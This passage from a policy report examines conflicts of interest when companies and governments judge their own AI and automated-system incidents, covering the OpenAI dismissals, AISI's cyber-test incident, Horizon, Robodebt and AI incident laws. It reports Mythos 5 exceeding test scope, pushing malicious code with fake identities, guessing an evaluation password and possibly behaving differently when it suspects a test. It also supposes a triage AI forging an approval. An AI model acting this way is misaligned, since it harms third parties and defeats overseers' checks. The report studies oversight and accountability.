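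Not For Private Gain also found that, ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, though the deadline had not passed. It had already added two people, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, which is a weaker tie than owning shares.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) linked them to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

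OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the three researchers' dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few details. The researchers disputed this account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

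Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the three shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy by telling a reviewer something the reviewer needs to know.

The dismissals came six weeks after METR published its report on the break-in, so they could not have changed it, but they are likely to damage the next investigation. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who hears that a colleague was dismissed over communication with METR, but not what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible.

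In its work at Anthropic, METR relied solely on staff interviews to check whether the company's written answers matched what employees believed. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report, Anthropic itself replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. If employees stay quiet, a reviewer may get only the company's official account.

OpenAI was also judging its own case here, because it ruled on the conduct of people who had dealt with its investigator. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an outside review should not give every employee permission to share anything with anyone. But the company could agree in advance what staff may tell the reviewer, and let somebody outside the company decide whether they went too far. Anthropic has done part of this by allowing its employees to share confidential information about the four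 intrusions with METR.

### Who chooses, pays and admits the reviewer

Reviewers also depend on the company to appoint them and give them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when a review takes place, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes.

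A company can limit a reviewer's access even after inviting the reviewer in. On 9 September 2026 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood, another outside reviewer, data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any of their requests. The office also asked whether the reviewers had unrestricted access to the agents' logs for the whole episode. These were questions, not findings, but readers need the answers before relying on a report about the incident.

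Payment is the most familiar conflict of interest, and the history of financial auditing offers many lessons about it. AI evaluators have no common practice on payment. METR took none for its investigation at OpenAI, while SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but someone else must then fund the work.

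Shares are harder to deal with. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out holding equity in the company under evaluation, but a rule about the organisation may not cover its staff. A researcher who moves from an AI company to an evaluator might keep shares in the old employer, and these could be worth far more than a salary at a nonprofit. Waiting a year or two before reviewing that company would not help, because the researcher would still own the shares. Selling them would help, as would staying off reviews of that company and perhaps of its closest competitors. The same problem can arise on a company's board. The California terms require the corporation's independent directors to have no "interest that could compromise their judgment", but the board decides what qualifies.

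### Proposed remedies

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most developed set of remedies. Its authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. Not every author endorses every proposal. The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, for example in a public register of conflicts that covers individuals as well as organisations. It also proposes standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

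The field is small, and many of the people who can assess a frontier model learned how by working on one. A strict cooling-off period would keep them out just when Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly. Barring people only from reviewing their former employers would exclude fewer of them than barring them from all auditing, and would still deal with the strongest conflicts.

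The paper also addresses METR's warning about gaming, through four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the authors recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors get more access to confidential information, rely less on company statements and look more broadly at the company. At level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

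METR's 2025 review had unusually good access but still depended on the company's honesty. For now, an outside judge can reduce the influence of a developer's bias but can't rule out deceit. A label stating the review's level of assurance would at least keep readers from assuming that it does both.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose that serious incidents trigger a new review. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could each choose whether to invite outside reviewers after a break-in, but under this proposal a company would not have that choice.

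Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published how it applies each part. It never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Companies see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also tells readers when it thinks its access was too limited to judge something important.

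Anthropic's general veto over METR's 2026 reviews would be hard to reconcile with those practices, even though Anthropic never used it. But a standard like this binds only evaluators, so if SecureBio refuses a contract with bad terms, the developer can hire a less strict evaluator or none at all. A rule requiring developers to use evaluators who meet the standard would prevent this.

### The companies' case for judging in-house

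The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, accepts that outsiders are useful but maintains that they cannot replace internal safety processes. It argues mainly that internal teams understand their systems and how they built them, while few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The field also has no agreed technical standards, so different evaluators' results may not be properly comparable.

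The Forum also wants companies to give assessors only the information they need and to protect model weights and training data. Repeating a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible without revealing trade secrets. Reviewing the company's documents takes less of both, but the Forum acknowledges that safeguards may not work as the documents describe.

Much of this is right. METR, for example, could not have discovered on its own how Anthropic had trained Opus 4's reasoning. But these arguments better support letting the developer run the tests and hold the sensitive material than letting it decide what the results mean. To see that a box marked "below 50%" could not establish a very low risk, METR needed to have the questionnaire and no stake in the answer, but it did not need to rerun Anthropic's survey.

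The Forum also lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, according to what is "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers are well placed to know when a test would be informative, but they also know when it would be embarrassing. Under this arrangement, outsiders can't tell whether a developer chose the timing to learn more or to avoid embarrassment.

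## Governments judging their own automated systems

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, discovered that models in one of their tests had been acting against real people on the internet. AISI designed the test, reported the incident, and was the first to judge how serious it was.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Staff had run seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept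 it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Some of its instructions also misled the model into treating the task as impossible within the rules. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the way the field tests models "indefensible", but commended AISI for promising to run no more tests without real-time monitoring and a way to switch the agent off.

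AISI was also more careful than Anthropic, which five days earlier had accepted its models' own accounts of what they believed. AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Its report was still flattering to AISI in places. It described the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" in a controlled evaluation, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and general network monitoring caught it three days later.

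### Who else examined the AISI incident

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The two had worked closely and shared findings, so their analyses were not fully independent.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and out of scope, but even after 16 edits it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

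In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. It also noted that AISI had enabled internet access on purpose and no longer did so as standard. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository.

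AISI had an interest in blaming the model and Anthropic in blaming the test, but neither made much of its excuse, perhaps because each knew that the other had the transcripts. They disagreed about why newer Claude models behave better. Anthropic suggested that improved training may have contributed. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples and the newer Opus 5.5 in none, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. AISI therefore could not tell whether they were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. AISI's caution was useful because Anthropic sells the newer models.

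XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight further runs and found Mythos 5 repeatedly guessing the evaluation computer's password in six of them. In August, AISI had written that no agent tried to attack its systems. Both statements could be true if AISI did not count the computer it had given the model, but someone who read only AISI's report would not have known to ask about that computer.

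AISI's October analysis covered only the model's alignment, and AISI dealt with its own security changes separately. That leaves METR to judge AISI's conduct as a tester, since it is to review this incident as well as Anthropic's. METR runs similar evaluations, so it has a stake in what counts as reasonable practice. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

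AISI, like METR, also relies on the companies it judges to give it access to their models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported in September that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to AISI. Nothing shows that this was a response to the incident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices such as blocking internet access by default. The practices are sensible, but the request means that a developer is setting conditions for a state assessor.

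Parliament could judge AISI's conduct, though it has had some trouble arranging to meet AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that a July request for a meeting about a different inquiry had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI gave evidence to the committee on 13 October.

Another committee chair, Chi Onwurah, has asked how far recusal can protect the state's independence from AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked the AI minister whether a conflict could ever be too significant to manage through recusal. The question is fair because ARIA funds so much AI research that Clifford might have to withdraw from a large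 part of the job.

### The Post Office and Horizon

AISI published its own failings within a week, whereas the Post Office, a company owned by the British state, defended its Horizon software for almost two decades. The courts and a public inquiry have documented how it did so. Horizon is an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, not AI, but the case is relevant because the dispute was about whether the software or the person using it had made the mistake. For years the Post Office decided this itself, even though it owned the software.

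The Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting software in 1999. It held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, liable for the shortfalls that Horizon reported, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Any organisation in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, so the Post Office did not have to persuade the police or the public prosecutor first. Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of those cases. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it and Fujitsu, the software's supplier, held the evidence of whether Horizon worked.

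The law of evidence made this worse, because from 2000 English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters had to find that evidence without access to Fujitsu's records of known errors. If nobody could explain a shortfall, the presumption favoured the Post Office.

In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote an internal review that defended Horizon. He later told the public inquiry that the managing director had asked him only for the reasons to be confident in the system. The review advised against an independent investigation. Ismay reasoned that the Post Office would have to disclose one in court, and that any sign it doubted Horizon would halt its prosecutions and raise questions about people already in prison. His unusually frank reasoning shows why an interested party should not decide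 whether to investigate itself.

At about the same time, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug that corrupted branch accounts, and noted that it could affect legal cases. That October the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, over a shortfall of about £74,000. Misra blamed Horizon, but the jury never heard about the bug. It convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

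### The hiring and dismissal of Second Sight

The Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, in 2012 under pressure from members of Parliament. The firm's interim report of July 2013 found no evidence of system-wide problems but disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches.

A week later Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Gareth Jenkins had known about bugs in Horizon and had not told the courts. Jenkins was a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence the Post Office had used to defend Horizon in court. The Post Office brought few prosecutions after the warning, but until 2020 it kept Clarke's advice from the people it had already convicted.

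Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme. It asked for the Post Office's legal files on the prosecutions and complained to Parliament that it could not get them. In March 2015 the Post Office closed the group overseeing the scheme and gave Second Sight notice, saying it had finished its own investigation of the complaints. The firm was about to complete its second report, which criticised how the Post Office investigated shortfalls.

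Second Sight's investigation shows the value and the limits of hiring an outsider. The firm found in about a year what defendants had been unable to prove in a decade, even though the Post Office was paying it. But the Post Office used its control as the client to withhold files and end the contract.

The Post Office had one more chance to correct itself in private in 2016, when its chairman, Tim Parker, received a review by the barrister Jonathan Swift that recommended further work on Horizon and on past prosecutions. On legal advice, Parker did not show the review to the full board.

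### The recusal application and the court's findings

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil case against the Post Office. On 15 March 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled largely in their favour on the terms of their contracts and sharply criticised several Post Office witnesses. Six days later, during a second trial, about Horizon, the Post Office asked Fraser to recuse himself.

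The Post Office argued that Fraser had commented on matters that belonged to later trials and so appeared to have made up his mind. Parker took no part in the board's decision to apply, because he also chaired the courts service. Fraser refused the application in April. In May the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal and found that the application had no substance.

After years of judging complaints about its own software, the Post Office accused the first judge to rule on them of bias. If it had succeeded, the second trial would have had to restart before another judge, and the claimants, who relied on a commercial funder, might not have been able to afford that. A rich litigant can therefore use recusal rules to block a case. The Court of Appeal answered that a judge does not show bias by hearing the evidence and finding against a party.

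In his December 2019 judgment on Horizon, Fraser found that the original version was not remotely robust and that its bugs had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu staff could also alter those accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. Fraser called the Post Office's approach "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Post Office had settled the case a few days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs.

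In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute because individual appeals were taking too long.

### The Horizon inquiry

The government set up a public inquiry in 2020 under Wyn Williams, a retired judge, and gave it the power to compel evidence in 2021. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered the human cost and compensation. Williams concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, had known or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, but the organisation had "maintained the fiction that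 its data was always accurate".

Even after losing in court, the Post Office still judged part of its own case, because it kept some control of the remedy. It ran the largest compensation scheme itself, and Williams criticised it for being unnecessarily adversarial in its first offers.

No single recusal rule would have prevented all this. Banning the Post Office from bringing private prosecutions would have left the decision to public prosecutors, but those in Scotland and Northern Ireland also obtained convictions using Horizon data. They had no more access to the error records than the defendants did. A duty to disclose those records would probably have helped more, if someone outside the Post Office had enforced it.

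### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, which used automated arithmetic rather than AI, was simpler than Horizon and caused harm faster. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used people's annual tax records to calculate whether it had overpaid them welfare. It divided a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have claimed dishonestly or by mistake. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

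Several internal or partly internal checks failed. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful, but the proposal ministers approved omitted this warning. In 2017 tribunal members ruled against some of the debts. The department did not appeal, and few people heard of the rulings because decisions at that level were not published. The department also paid the consultancy PwC about A$850,000 for a review but never obtained a final report. The independent Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but focused on fairness and administration and did not settle whether the scheme was legal.

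In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes could compel ministers and officials to produce documents and answer questions in public. The commission traced the 2014 warning through the departments, established who had known of it, and found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

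The Ombudsman and Holmes were both outsiders, so independence alone does not explain the difference. The Ombudsman relied largely on the departments' cooperation, while Holmes questioned their staff under oath. Timing also mattered, because the government had already conceded in court in 2019 that averaging was unlawful. The politicians who set up the Royal Commission in 2022 had also just defeated the party that ran the scheme, so they had much less to lose from an investigation than their predecessors.

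Robodebt then led to a dispute about recusal. Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. Its head, Paul Brereton, had declared a past professional connection with one of the six and left the formal decision to a deputy. The commission's inspector found that Brereton had still been too involved, taking part in discussions and helping to shape the published reasons. He could therefore still influence the people making the decision. A former High Court judge reconsidered the matter, and in February 2025 the commission announced that it would investigate.

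### Secrecy as a reason for self-investigation

Governments sometimes have a stronger reason than most companies to judge their own systems, because details of a weapon or an intelligence system may help an enemy. Some AI laws exempt military uses for the same reason. The argument is that only people inside the military or intelligence service can see the evidence, so only they can judge it.

A published inquiry into harm caused by an AI-assisted military or security system would be the best test of this claim. No government appears to have released one with enough evidence for outsiders to assess, so they cannot tell whether military and security services investigate such systems honestly.

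The nearest published case involves older automation. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the border of Iraq and Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew, after the Patriot system classified it as an incoming missile. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated, and the Ministry of Defence published its main findings the following year. The board blamed several things, including the system's broad criteria for recognising such missiles, the training of the American crew, and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. The air force was not a neutral judge, because its own equipment may have helped cause the accident. But the ministry did publish criticism of an ally's weapon during a war, so secrecy did not prevent all disclosure.

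Courts and inquiries have also let outsiders see secret evidence. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, the retired judge John Saunders heard evidence in closed session from officers of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In 2023 he reported that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to take action that might have prevented the attack. The officers' evidence also differed from the official account MI5 had given the inquiry. The case did not involve software, but it shows that an outsider with access to secrets can learn something that the service's own summary leaves out.

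AISI did something similar on a smaller scale. Järviniemi and colleagues write that its terms with Anthropic allowed a few researchers on each side to read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR. A defence ministry could use the same arrangement with stricter vetting.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees the evidence and how much of it the public can read, but a much weaker reason to let the unit that operated the system rule on the incident. The harder problem is that the government usually decides who receives clearance and which findings to release, so a state that wants to avoid criticism can appoint an outsider and still block the result.

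## What AI laws and the UN's AI panel require of those who judge

Most AI laws let the developer decide first whether an event counts as an incident, and require a report only if it does. Two such laws now apply, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. A third, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its own law over 2027 and 2028.

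| Law | Who first classifies the event | Who must investigate the cause | Who can overrule the developer | Conflict rules for assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Developer, though the user organisation must also alert the regulator | Developer | National regulator | Regulator must be impartial |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | Developer; the Commission may run its own evaluation | European Commission | Members of the scientific panel must be independent of developers and publish their interests |
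| California | Developer | Nobody | A court, if the attorney general sues | None for outside evaluators |
| New York | Developer | Nobody | A court, if the attorney general sues | None for outside evaluators |
| Illinois | Developer | Nobody | A court, if the attorney general sues | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other |

### The European rules

The AI Act's most detailed incident rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and emergency triage. The European Commission's current text of *Article 73* requires the developer to report a serious incident to a national regulator once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is 15 days after the developer or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for serious disruption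 of critical infrastructure.

The developer then investigates its own system and takes corrective action. It must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could affect a later finding about the cause. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified of the incident, so it may have to act before the developer has finished investigating, with little information beyond the developer's first report.

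The organisation using the system must also report serious incidents it identifies, which gives the regulator a second source. If it cannot reach the developer within 24 hours, it takes over the developer's duties, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since changed the act. The Commission designed it partly to postpone the high-risk rules and proposed December 2027 as the latest date for most systems, so Article 73 may have little to apply to before then. The Commission also missed the act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on what to report. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared on 26 September, and only as a draft for consultation.

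Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report separately to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce their duties. It can run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its reporting deadlines include two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code also calls for developers to keep relevant records before an incident, since evidence may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice one.

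The code requires developers to use qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises these as cases where the model has already been proven comparably safe, or where the developer has failed to find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer initially decides whether either exception applies, and it chooses the evaluators. It also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the evaluators are closer to expert witnesses than to judges.

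They may not be well-informed witnesses either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code promises "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

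The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Panel members must be independent of every AI developer and must publish a declaration of interests, which is the strictest rule on individuals in any of these laws. An alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not oblige it to.

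The Commission therefore has the authority to overrule a developer, but it needs staff who can judge when to do so. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They warned that if the Commission recruited in its ordinary way, the best candidates would go to bodies like the UK institute instead.

### California, New York and Illinois

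Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The office must review the report, but the act gives it no express power to investigate the cause or reject the developer's explanation. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that names no companies.

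The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But the attorney general has to know about an event before suing over it, and a developer that has classified the event as minor has no reason to mention it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger is more useful because a developer can't delay the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. A court could look at what the developer's staff knew on a given day and decide that the company should have reported.

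New York's act lacks California's whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This is another weakness, because employees are often the only people who could reveal that a developer misclassified something.

Neither state requires an outside audit. An early version of New York's bill did, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill passed. The governor later pressed for further changes, reportedly threatening to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

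Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. From 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The bill's text before signature, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer from tying payment to the audit's result.

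These rules are stricter for firms than for people. The auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest, but the act does not expressly disqualify an employee who owns shares in the developer. It also sets no waiting period for people who move between the auditor and the developer. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the independence and competence requirements to limit the number of qualified auditors significantly at first, which may explain the leniency toward individuals.

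The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can redact the auditor's report before the state receives it. By contrast, New York and Illinois fund their own regulators through charges on developers, and a developer cannot respond to criticism by taking its fees to a different regulator.

The Illinois audit would address incidents only indirectly, because it covers the developer's safety framework and published reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate part of the act. An auditor could check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but would not necessarily decide whether it had classified a particular incident correctly.

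Illinois also has a rule that looks like recusal inside the company. Developers must share employees' anonymous safety complaints with officers and directors every quarter, but they need not share a complaint with an officer or director accused in it. The rule is weak because it doesn't forbid the company from showing that person the complaint or letting them help decide how to respond.

### One death under two laws

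Suppose that in 2028 a Californian developer sells a triage system, built on its own frontier model, to a hospital in Dublin. The hospital requires a nurse to approve any change to the order in which doctors see patients. One night the system, instructed to shorten waiting times, moves a patient down the queue and records an approval that no nurse gave. The patient dies. The next morning (day 0), the hospital finds the false entry and tells the developer.

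If the EU's high-risk rules apply by then, the developer must report as soon as it suspects that the system caused the death, and by day 10 at the latest. If it waits until day 10, the regulator has until day 17 to act. The developer might instead conclude that the patient would have died anyway, and that there was therefore no serious incident to report. But the hospital has a separate duty to alert the regulator if it disagrees.

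In California, the event must be reported only if it fits one of four definitions. The closest is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", but SB 53 does not define loss of control. The developer must report the false approval by day 15 if it thinks the event qualifies, but will report nothing if it treats the event as an ordinary software error.

The false approval was also a kind of deception, but SB 53 covers deception only when a model uses it against its own developer's controls and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The act defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Here the system deceived a hospital, and one person died.

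SB 53 also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death. This could be the most important deadline if other hospitals were still using the system, but it too depends on the developer recognising a critical safety incident. The hospital could report the death to California as a member of the public, though the Office of Emergency Services would not have to review the report.

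The developer's choice between "loss of control" and "software error" could therefore decide whether anyone in California looks at the case. An honest developer could still choose wrongly, as Anthropic did in July 2026 when it accepted its models' accounts of what they had believed.

### Bills before Congress

A federal bill would make fewer reports depend on actual harm. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) reports that Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates the introduced text 1 July.

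The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in the text released by Moran, gives developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model's attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems. It also covers serious near misses, where only luck or a third party prevented harm. It exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but Anthropic had not designed its capture-the-flag exercises to make models attack real companies. Anthropic would probably have had to report the four intrusions under this bill if the department had designated the models. The intrusions probably did not meet California's definition, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

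Moran's bill would give the department subpoena powers to check whether developers were complying. In exchange, governments could not use the reports to regulate a developer or bring enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger. This protection should encourage candour, but it also means investigators would need to establish liability from other evidence.

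The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bring in outside judges. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time, and would assess whether the developer had followed its own rules and whether its precautions were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

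The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry. However, it would prevent states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary cites the Illinois, New York and California laws as examples of what this clause targets. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) notes that three of the bill's four definitions of an incident require no harm, but that the government could act only on large events.

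Companies have objected that such schemes are costly and intrusive. An industry critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan.

A lighter scheme might not require evaluators to be licensed, and might let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

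Dropping the licences would probably be a mistake. If nobody can disqualify an evaluator, a developer that dislikes a strict one can look for a more lenient one, even under a rule against financial ties.

The court test is harder to assess, because a judge is more independent than a cabinet secretary. In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) criticises the department for imposing and then reversing the suspension at its own discretion. A court test would guard against that, but it would keep a suspect model in use until the government had won its case. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a provisional order, then would have to justify the decision if the developer asked for a hearing. That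 seems the better default when the danger is imminent, provided the hearing is quick.

### The UN's scientific panel

The forty members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence assess the scientific evidence on AI for governments, so a conflict of interest could distort what governments believe about the risks. The panel does not judge incidents and cannot overrule a developer or a state.

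Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General shortlisted them, and member states appointed them. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden found no declarations of members' interests in the panel's preliminary report. The report lists the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. No rule on when a member must withdraw from a topic appears to be public.

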